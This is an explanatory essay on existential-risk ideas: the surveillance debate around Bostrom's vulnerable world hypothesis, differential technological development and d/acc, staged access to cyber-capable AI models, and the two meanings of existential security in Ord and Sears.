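### The dispute over surveillance

Some readers in the effective altruism community accuse Bostrom of handling a dangerous political idea too casually. They object that his article, published in a policy journal, spends only a few sentences on how worldwide surveillance could go wrong and does not engage with the history of totalitarian surveillance. Defenders reply that he claims only that general protection would require such a system if the world is vulnerable, not that anyone should build one.

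The text supports the defenders on the logic of the argument. Bostrom says his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He also quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that a system of compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands, even if officials had used it scrupulously for years.

The critics are right about the emphasis. Bostrom describes his imaginary monitoring system in detail, including the device worn around each person's neck, but does not examine any surveillance state that has existed. In a box of policy implications near the start, he writes that general protection against easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". His warnings come many pages later, so an official who read only the box would miss them.

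Some passages also lean towards the system. Bostrom writes that building it might be worthwhile even if it made totalitarianism more likely. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This is a prediction, but it is easy to misread as a recommendation.

Bostrom's choice of threshold causes a further difficulty. His main hypothesis concerns disasters from which humanity could recover, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. Anyone who shares his view that existential risk comes first should hesitate to accept a higher risk of such a tyranny in return for a lower risk of a recoverable disaster. The case for surveillance is stronger in the version of the hypothesis that he set aside, where technology threatens existential catastrophe.

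History gives some support to this worry. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have carried out many of the deadliest acts on record, including the Khmer Rouge's killing of nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. Vietnam ended that regime by invading, but under a single world government there would be no neighbouring state to intervene.

Ćirković defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, among others, by saying that the proposed measures grow only in proportion to the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument about timing, because if a government has to build the system before a threat appears, it cannot yet know what would be proportionate.

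Brewer first assumes the best case, in which good people run an effective, global and democratically approved system. Even then, she expects less free thought, less eccentricity and perhaps less trust, along with dependence on a single line of defence. She then drops the assumptions one at a time. If the system missed some attackers, for instance, everyone could be less prepared because they believed they were safe. She concludes that the harms probably outweigh the benefits, though she says she is not very confident. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) count the dangers of exceptional measures among the problems the whole field has to deal with.

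Nielsen looks for a solution in "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof where possible. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to do far less harm. He thinks better designs remain largely unexplored because past surveillance systems mostly lacked outside oversight and served the regime. But Apple, unlike a government, cannot imprison people, and a government's safeguards would have to survive a later government that wanted to remove them. Nielsen leaves the design for future work.

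### What the press did with the black ball

In an online discussion of the paper, some early readers worried that the paper's description of a panopticon was so vivid that it would spread on its own, and one suggested making the passage duller. Another reader had seen only one press report on the paper, a nuanced article in the *Financial Times*.

Other coverage was cruder. The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) opens with the questions of whether a "deranged lunatic" will soon be able to hold the world hostage and whether leaders can do anything to stop "this inevitable tragedy". The headline presents an open question as a prediction. It also reduces four types of vulnerability to one, leaving out the states, drivers and careful scientists who might devastate civilisation without wanting to.

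Bostrom's own short versions of the hypothesis also left out part of the argument. In a 2019 WIRED interview, *Technology That Could End Humanity*, he said that at some level of technology civilisation "gets decimated by default". Oxford's page about the paper, which links to his TED2019 talk, uses a similar phrase. In the paper, "by default" refers to a long condition about policing, global governance and human motives. Someone who hears only the short version won't know about this condition, and may conclude that the only choice is to stop technology or wait for disaster. Bostrom's 2021 essay with van der Merwe in *Aeon* had room for more of the argument.

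Scholars also simplified the hypothesis. Manheim introduces it as a claim about an advance that leads to extinction by default, and Nielsen refers to species that wipe themselves out. Bostrom's formal threshold is far lower than extinction, but his image of a ball that "destroys" civilisation makes it easy to read the hypothesis this way.

### DNA synthesis and the question of influence

The article's narrower proposals are much closer to what governments do. Bostrom proposes having a few monitored companies supply synthetic DNA in place of privately owned machines, requiring suppliers to know more about their customers, and licensing amateur biologists.

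Governments have mostly relied on the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A company that receives an order checks the requested sequence against those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is legitimate. Leading suppliers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 White House framework went further by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and it also covered makers of benchtop synthesis machines. An executive order in May 2025 directed the White House science office to revise or replace that framework.

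This approach shares Bostrom's aim but omits the central feature of his plan, since it does not limit the number of suppliers and accepts that laboratories will own machines. Screening also began about a decade before the article came out, which is further evidence against his influence.

The endnotes suggest that Bostrom drew on existing biosecurity policy and research, rather than policymakers drawing on him. He supports his proposal for background checks by citing existing American rules for people who handle dangerous pathogens, a subject that had gained importance since the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also cites Lewis and colleagues on the growing importance of biological information. A later official might still have used his article, but showing that would require a citation or a drafting record.

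On this evidence, policymakers have made little use of the vulnerable world hypothesis. DNA screening is the closest match between the article and government practice, but this match does not show that the article influenced policy. Nearly all the demonstrable uptake is by scholars and forum writers who cite the article to argue with it.

### AI-assisted attacks

The dispute over open-weight AI models in 2026 raised a similar question about what happens when many people gain abilities that only experts once had. If AI let many people make biological weapons, as Dario Amodei fears, that could be a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's terms. This resemblance is not evidence that Amodei took the idea from Bostrom, because people reached the same argument without him. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *WIRED* in 2000 that new technologies could put mass destruction within reach of individuals.

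The concept fits cyberattacks less well. Bostrom mentions hackers mainly as evidence about motives, since some already disable city services for money and others attack out of ideology or curiosity. He expects far fewer people to be willing to use nuclear weapons. The maintainers of PHP could repair the flaws of October 2026, and the damage was far below Bostrom's threshold. An AI-assisted cyberattack would probably reach that threshold only if it set off the kind of cascade Manheim describes, with power, food and payment systems failing together.

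## What is differential technological development, and who practises it?

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, in the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. It requires much less of governments than worldwide surveillance does. Some investors, research funders and AI companies already work in ways that resemble it.

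### Why the order matters

Bostrom's argument starts from the premise that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating "nanobots", a prominent worry at the time, could be fatal. Bostrom also rejected giving up technology altogether, because he counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster.

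People can affect how fast each technology develops, and sometimes which of two comes first. In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the objection that steering research is futile. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. The forum post *Differential technological development* reproduces his answer that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He added that scientists often call cuts to their funding futile but almost never say this of increases,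 although the same logic applies.

An invented example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a weapon will exist in 10 years and a defence against it in 20, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 18%. Developing the defence five years sooner, or the weapon five years later, cuts it to about 10%. Delaying both by five years leaves the risk unchanged. Halving the speed of all research widens the gap to 20 years and raises the risk to about 33%.

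By the same arithmetic, doubling the speed of all research would also cut the risk to 10%, which helps explain why some optimists favour faster progress in general. But faster progress could bring the next weapon sooner. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the forum post quotes, thinks general progress matters less in the long run than its direction. Replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made life in the 19th century more pleasant, but the same later events would have happened 100 years early.

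In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord emphasised acceleration. He wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people may still be able to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

### Differential progress

Other writers have widened the idea beyond technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which also covers philosophy and theory, because they thought safe AI would depend on solving certain problems in decision theory first. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis defines "differential progress" more broadly, as prioritising risk-reducing developments of any kind over risk-increasing ones. The spread of democracy or emotional stability would count if it reduced risk.

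Differential technological development is narrower than doing good. Mosquito nets save infants from malaria whether or not they affect the risk of catastrophe, and delaying a very useful, only slightly risky technology could be a mistake even if it reduced risk.

The wider concept is harder to use because a research funder can compare two vaccine projects but can hardly compare a vaccine with a campaign for democracy. One reader of the post pointed out that economists have a related concept, "directed technical change", which concerns what steers inventors towards one kind of technology instead of another. Economists have mostly used it to study wage inequality.

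### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

The most thorough treatment, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), began as a preprint by five researchers, three of them at Bostrom's institute. They wrote it for the field of "responsible innovation", which studies how to steer research towards ends that society accepts. They argued that this field had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, and that governments could also use some technologies to reduce the risks from others.

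They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. The examples below come from Sandberg's 2024 book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which is partly based on the preprint.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology | Carbon capture at power plants; permissive action links on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags |
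| Substitute technology | Does the same job with less risk | Clean energy; replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals |

The categories of technology overlap, since a seat belt is a safety device but also part of the car. Sandberg's account of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, shows why safety features should come early. The American military resented the locks and was slow to install them on weapons it already had. It may also have set the codes to a row of zeros.

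The preprint's main precedent is low-emission energy. Governments and companies invested in solar panels for decades while the panels were too expensive to compete. The price of a panel fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90%. Early buyers therefore made solar power competitive with fossil fuels sooner. Sandberg thinks this is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and relied on national rivalry.

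Solar power shows that people can deliberately speed up a protective technology. It came generations after fossil fuels but still helped, because the damage from burning them builds up slowly. An engineered pandemic would leave no time to develop a defence after it began. Solar panels also have customers, whereas few people will pay for a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made, so public funders would have to cover more of the cost.

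### When can anyone change the timing?

Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that delaying a technology tends to work when it needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Nuclear weapons need such facilities, and few people want human cloning. States agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before anyone had used them in battle. The Red Cross called this the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868.

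Bans tend to fail against technologies that people can develop cheaply and out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but code crossed borders too easily. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals went on inventing new ones. Open, law-abiding researchers are easier to slow down than people who already ignore the law, so a policy of delay may work least well on those most likely to do harm.

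*Thinking Out Loud*, an online commentary on the preprint, quotes Sandbrink and colleagues as saying that delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors are ahead in the research.

Acceleration needs less agreement, because one willing funder can start a useful project even if all the others mistakenly turn it down. This is the favourable side of the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg expects the best results from neglected or simple technologies that build on something that already works and act directly on the danger. He adds that it is often a good sign when the work is unglamorous.

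Both halves of the strategy require foresight. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a dilemma named after the historian of science David Collingridge. Early in a technology's development, people can still change its course but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, too many others depend on it for them to change it.

Some effects are nevertheless easy to foresee. Physicists knew long before the first atomic bomb that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Gradual improvement also makes prediction easier, because people can learn from earlier versions. But experts can miss a great deal. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth bombers.

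Sandberg's clearest example of success is encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which cryptographers began developing long before anyone could build a computer able to break the older methods. This preparation proved useful sooner than expected, since the new standards were ready before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings in December 2026. But developing the defence was only part of the task, because most of the internet had not yet switched to it.

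### How the term became "risk-sensitive innovation"

Sandbrink and colleagues changed the title of their preprint twice. In October 2022 the subtitle of *Differential technology development* described the approach as "a responsible innovation principle". By the December 2023 revision this had become "an innovation governance consideration", and the abstract presented the approach as one lens among others, not a substitute for broader governance. *Science and Public Policy* published the article in July 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), which renamed the approach and kept "differential technological development" only as a keyword.

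Neither the abstract nor the keywords explain the new name. In 2022 the five had considered "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress", but decided that a version of Bostrom's term would fit best into the literature on responsible innovation. They or the journal's reviewers may later have concluded that it would not. Each successive title claims less than the last, and a policy reader who has never heard of Bostrom can understand the final one. Its abbreviation, RSI, may confuse AI researchers, who already use it for "recursive self-improvement".

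The change in wording makes the concept's influence harder to trace. An official who adopts the idea from the journal will probably write "risk-sensitive innovation", and a search for Bostrom's phrase will miss it. Even insiders have misdated the concept. Sandberg's chapter dates Bostrom's first articulation of it to 2014, but Bostrom had defined it in 2002.

### Defensive acceleration

The most popular version came from outside academia. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) describes it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted faster technological progress with few restraints. Buterin agreed that delay usually does harm, but thought AI was different enough from other technologies to deserve special care.

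Buterin called his position "d/acc". Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. He explicitly linked the idea to Bostrom's concept, telling effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

That emphasis leads to a disagreement. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", although he added in a footnote that citizens should be able to watch those doing the surveillance. Buterin objects to plans for saving the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He wants technologies that both help people defend themselves and spread power.

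A technology can meet one of these aims but not the other. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people but works best when a few companies control the supply.

Buterin also stresses speeding up defence more than slowing offence, whereas Bostrom and the preprint stressed both, as the forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes.

Buterin returned to the idea of slowing AI in his January 2025 update. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) summarises his two proposals for AI: legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop it, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. He meant the pause to last a year or two at a critical moment. The ability to impose such a pause is itself a great concentration of power. He tried to limit this danger by having several international bodies approve the hardware's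 continued use each week, with no way to approve some machines and not others.

*去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), a Chinese translation of the update, also lists signs of progress, including open-source vaccines, more attention to indoor air quality, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Most of this work would probably have gone ahead without the essay, and Community Notes began nearly three years before it, as a pilot called Birdwatch. The essay's clearest achievement was to give people in separate fields a common name for their work. In November 2024 an Ethereum conference held a one-day summit on d/acc, which covered biological defence, computer security and decentralised AI, among other subjects. Buterin spoke there (*The d/acc Vision*, 2024).

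### Who pays for defensive technology?

Entrepreneur First, a British investor that helps people start companies, took up the name when it set up a def/acc programme for founders of defensive technology companies. The podcast 80,000 Hours promoted the programme in its interview with Buterin. The programme draws on Bostrom's idea indirectly, through Buterin's modified version.

Larger government programmes have similar aims, but governments have long funded defence and safety research, so these programmes don't show that Bostrom influenced them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has funded ways to control or reverse gene editing. It also ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found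 18 real flaws. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI under human control.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, applies the idea within AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that funders can influence which uses of AI mature first. They wanted to speed up the development of tools for forecasting and judging evidence, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for tackling particular risks, for example by automating safety research. Ways to do this include collecting the data a tool needs, paying for computing power and removing obstacles to its use. If AI is advancing quickly, getting such a tool even a few months earlier could make a difference.

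This approach doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI as a whole is protective or dangerous. But it assumes that developers can improve particular uses without improving the underlying models much, which is more plausible for a verification tool than for automated research.

In his doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management*, Sandbrink suggests a modest way for ordinary funders to encourage safer research, inspired by efforts to cut carbon emissions. Virology projects would receive a tiered score for the danger of misuse, and a funder choosing between two equally good proposals would prefer the safer one. Researchers would then have a reason to propose safer work, without a ban on the alternative.

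### Giving defenders the first look

AI companies can also change the order in which people gain access to a finished model. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called this "differential access" and recommended it for computer security. A developer could promote an ability widely among defenders, restrict it to approved users or withhold it from nearly everyone, depending on how dangerous it is.

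Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is the leading example. In April 2026 the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

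In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI had also restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

The reasoning fits Bostrom's concept closely. Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it before attackers have a model good enough to find it. But the benefit depends on how quickly defenders act, and when Anthropic announced Glasswing, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The PHP maintainers left a flaw unrepaired for two years after finding it, so small volunteer projects may need money and people more than better ways to find flaws.

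Choosing who counts as a defender also gives the developer a lot of power. Glasswing's launch partners were American organisations, mostly large companies. Someone who shares Buterin's concern about concentrated power could reasonably object that everyone else must rely on these organisations. Anthropic could answer that maintainers' fixes reach users everywhere, and that a public release would have given attackers access on the same day as defenders.

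All of this could have happened without Bostrom's article. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a way to use the model's abilities for defence, and security researchers had long told maintainers about flaws before telling the public. Researchers used to share only the flaws, but now a company is giving early access to the tool that finds them.

### Which technologies protect?

In 2002 Bostrom named superintelligence as a technology worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would class superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether such judgements follow what people worry about most at the time.

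Nielsen's other examples are just as hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A country with a missile shield may be more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation, even though the shield looks defensive. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens devastation, yet its purpose is to prevent war. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. *Beyond Defensive Technology* makes a similar point about bunkers, which might encourage their owners to start wars.

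The same problem is starker in software, where a program that finds flaws works equally well for the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. DARPA had its finalists publish their systems as open source, which helps any maintainer or attacker who wants to use them. In cases like this, it makes more sense to ask who gets the tool first and who can act on its results fastest than whether the tool is defensive.

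Sandberg accepts that the approach suits only some fields and expects it to work badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. He argues that people often disagree about whether a technology is good overall but less often about what would make it safer. Nielsen agrees that some current cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds review each line of work regularly. This is practical for a funder, who can stop paying for a project that turns out badly, but it would be less useful against irreversible mistakes.

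### Rival countries

Delay is hardest when governments compete. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, describes how each state may rush to deploy a risky technology because it expects a rival to benefit from deploying first. Bostrom's 2002 paper does little to solve this problem. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, but an advantage if countries "we identify as responsible" have them. Every government is likely to consider itself responsible, so rivals could all follow this advice and speed up the same dangerous technology.

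*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. He thought keeping military science separate from open science worked for "perhaps half a decade" at most. This is a strong argument against suppressing a technology permanently, but differential development needs only a delay, and five years could be enough if a defence is nearly ready.

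Longer delays are possible where one company controls an essential tool. Nielsen's example is ASML, a Dutch firm with an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China in 2018, and people in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to match. Such restrictions slow a rival rather than the technology itself, so they make the world safer only if the country that stays ahead uses its lead to proceed cautiously.

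Delaying AI alone could leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might have helped to control. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers delaying all risky technologies together, which would avoid this problem but may be hard to coordinate. If only AI can be delayed, the paper still favours delaying it by a year, because AI is probably the largest single risk. It advises against waiting for centuries, since other new technologies would arrive in the meantime.

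### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work, and the method later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. Critics say this brought money and talent into AI and shortened the time left to solve harder safety problems. Christiano, who helped invent the method, replied in 2023 that companies could have achieved much of the same effect in other ways, and that researchers had to solve the basic problem before they could study harder ones.

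A project can advance safety more than capability and still do harm. Suppose researchers need 50 more units of safety work and complete four a year, while dangerous AI needs 10 more units of capability work and developers complete one a year. Dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and adequate safety in 12.5. A project that adds two units of safety and one of capability brings adequate safety half a year closer and dangerous AI a year closer, so the gap grows from 2.5 years to three. At these invented rates, a project helps only if it yields more than four units of safety for each unit of capability.

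Slowing capability development while safety research continues would avoid this problem. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper in economic theory, describes two benefits of expanding a technology slowly: people learn how dangerous it is, and they gain time to build protections before its harms become harder to deal with.

The second benefit depends on what researchers achieve in that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) modelled several rules for pacing AI, including a ceiling on risk that slows development when necessary. When safety research was only a quarter as productive as in the paper's main estimate, the ceiling raised the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. It lowered the risk in each month, but slowed development so much that the risk lasted for many more months and added up to a higher total. The result is sensitive to how the model measures risk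 over time, but it gives anyone who proposes a delay a reason to fund safety research alongside it.

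## What does existential security mean, and why are there two versions of it?

The phrase "existential security" took on two meanings in 2020. For Ord, it is a goal for humanity, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, used it for a security policy that protects humankind as a whole, much as national security protects a state. He later studied why governments so often put their own countries first.

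### Why the risk has to keep falling

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving ten of them would be (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord notes is just 5% of the time it has survived so far. Under any constant risk, however low, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the centuries pass.

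The table shows how much depends on what happens to the risk after this century.

| Risk this century | Later centuries | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Risk stays the same | 16% | 0% |
| 1 in 6 | Risk falls by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% |
| 1 in 6 | Risk halves each century | 70% | 70% |
| 1 in 6 | Risk falls tenfold each century | 82% | 82% |
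| 1% | Risk stays the same | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | Risk falls by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% |

The bottom row is Ord's example, which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes. The same rate of decline gives a much worse result when the risk starts at one in six. Even if the risk fell tenfold every century, the total risk would be about 18%, nearly all of it in the present century.

The risk can also decline too slowly. If it went from one in six this century to one in seven the next, then one in eight and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be 5/(*n* + 5), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. Ord compares this total to a budget that humanity must spread over its entire future.

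The forum post points out an exception. If a physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, would end humanity's future in a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1%.

Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into two parts. "Preserving" humanity's potential means getting through the immediate dangers, and "protecting" it means building lasting safeguards so that later dangers never become as serious. He thinks the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort, because a good institution or a better understanding of risk can help for many centuries, and because humanity might run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. Once humanity is secure, he thinks it should take time to consider what to do with its future, which he calls the "long reflection".

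### Is this a "time of perils"?

Ord's goal is realistic only if today's high risk will fall to a low level after perhaps a few centuries. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after Sagan's phrase.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculated how much depends on it. Suppose the risk is *r* in each of *N* perilous centuries, and an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Most of the action's value comes from the term

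*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × V

where V is the value of the safe future that follows. The factor (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and it shrinks quickly as *N* grows.

If the risk is 20% per century during the perils, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth depends on how long the perils last and how far the risk then falls. If they last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If they last 20 centuries instead, it is worth three centuries. If they last two centuries but the risk then drops only to 1%, it is worth 1.6 centuries. The hypothesis therefore supports a high value only if the period of danger is short and the world afterwards is very safe.

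Thorstad doubts that it can. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. They need a reason to expect that humanity will learn to control it. Thorstad finds three such reasons in the literature.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord lists virtues, such as patience and unity, that a civilisation might acquire even if individuals do not. Thorstad objects that this lacks detail. Even if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times more important to it, and he thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change. But this calculation underrates unity. A united world would also be free of the arms races that create much of the danger, and no country could leave the work to others.

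Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner the best of the three. As in Jones's models of AI, a society values survival more as it grows richer, so it should move workers and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk may rise for several centuries but then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

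The remaining argument is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century, so removing them would hardly reduce total existential risk.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI could end the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing its risks. This omission matters because many of the people he is arguing with expect AI to determine this century whether that period ends.

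His objections are stronger against the hypothesis as a forecast than against existential security as a goal, because a goal can be worth pursuing even if success is unlikely. His model also gives a reason to take Ord's idea of protection seriously, since without lasting safeguards, surviving this century mostly means facing the same danger in the next one.

### Sears and the security of humankind

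Sears started from a theory of how something becomes a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, described this process in the 1990s and called it securitisation. In their account, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, and proposes measures that ordinary politics would not allow. If the audience accepts the claim, the measures become legitimate.

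Whether something counts as a security threat depends on more than the number of deaths. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) imagines a coal plant whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody in the affected country would expect their government to bomb the plant. If the country with the plant instead fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility.

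In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) kept the theory's logic of protection but made humankind the thing to protect. He thought the two existing frameworks, national security and human security, fell short. National security protects states, and he warned that applying it to existential threats could make them worse. For example, a country that builds nuclear weapons to protect itself adds to a danger that everyone shares. Human security, which spread in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence, but under it, the loss of everyone at once has no special importance.

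An AI-generated abstract of Sears's article lists the other elements of his framework:

- **Dangers:** threats that people create and that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at worst human extinction.
- **Means:** a broad range of capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience. National security relies more on military force and the balance of power.
- **Actors:** states, as now, together with global political institutions.
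- **Timeframe:** many generations.

Sears considered somewhat different dangers from Ord. He left out asteroids and other natural hazards, which matters little by Ord's estimates. He included a collapse of civilisation even if it is not permanent, so his framework covers some disasters that Ord would not call existential.

Sears probably arrived at the phrase independently. His article appeared shortly after *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, which left little time to write it in response, and it relied on a theory of security that plays no part in Ord's account. But he already knew people in existential-risk studies and shared their idea of the danger. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) recalls meeting him in 2019 and arranging for him to visit the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in March 2020. The pandemic prevented the visit, and Sears presented his article there remotely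 in May.

### The 2023 forum

Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35. He was there for a conference, where he had just presented a paper on why states fail to act on threats to humanity. That September, the journal *Global Policy* published a forum of five contributions on his work. Its editors, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), wrote that his 2020 article was still the most cited in the journal's series for early-career researchers.

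In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) praised Sears for making the field's assumptions about security explicit, but worried about who would speak for humanity. People have often used "humanity" and "civilisation" to justify violence against those they excluded from both. Any body that claimed to protect everyone would also have to decide what everyone needed, and the strongest states would be best placed to do so. Existential security could then become the work of a "global security elite" that extended existing hierarchies.

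They also objected to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be a distant condition that makes harm possible. There are far more such conditions than enemies, so emergency measures against all of them could spread into every part of life. Their main example is the worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

The best reply to the worry about power is that the strongest states already act in their own name, and Sears wanted to restrain them. In a 2021 paper, he argued that only the United States, Russia and China could destroy humanity alone, so mutual restraint would constrain those three most. He had also considered the question of who defines humanity in relation to his own work. According to Belfield, he wrote in 2020 that this work was "guilty of papering-over difference".

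The history of nuclear weapons gives both sides some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, and Sears counted non-proliferation as at least a partial success. But the treaty lets five states keep their weapons while the other members give up the right to have any. It made humanity safer while confirming a hierarchy, which is close to what Hobson and Corry feared.

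*Existential security and the governance challenge* (Bernstein, 2023) discusses what its subtitle calls the "antinomies of securitisation", which are conflicts between two principles that both seem sound. Belfield describes one that came up when Sears presented his article at Cambridge. Declaring an emergency may be the only way to make governments act and cooperate, but it can also justify policies that are illegitimate or make matters worse.

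One reply is that extraordinary measures need not suspend ordinary politics. In the 1980s scientists warned that the thinning ozone layer endangered life everywhere, and governments responded with a treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. This was an extraordinary demand on an industry, but legislatures ratified the treaty and its members amended it openly. The reply is less convincing for dangers that seem to leave no time for debate, which are the ones most likely to lead to emergency powers.

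### Why great powers put the nation first

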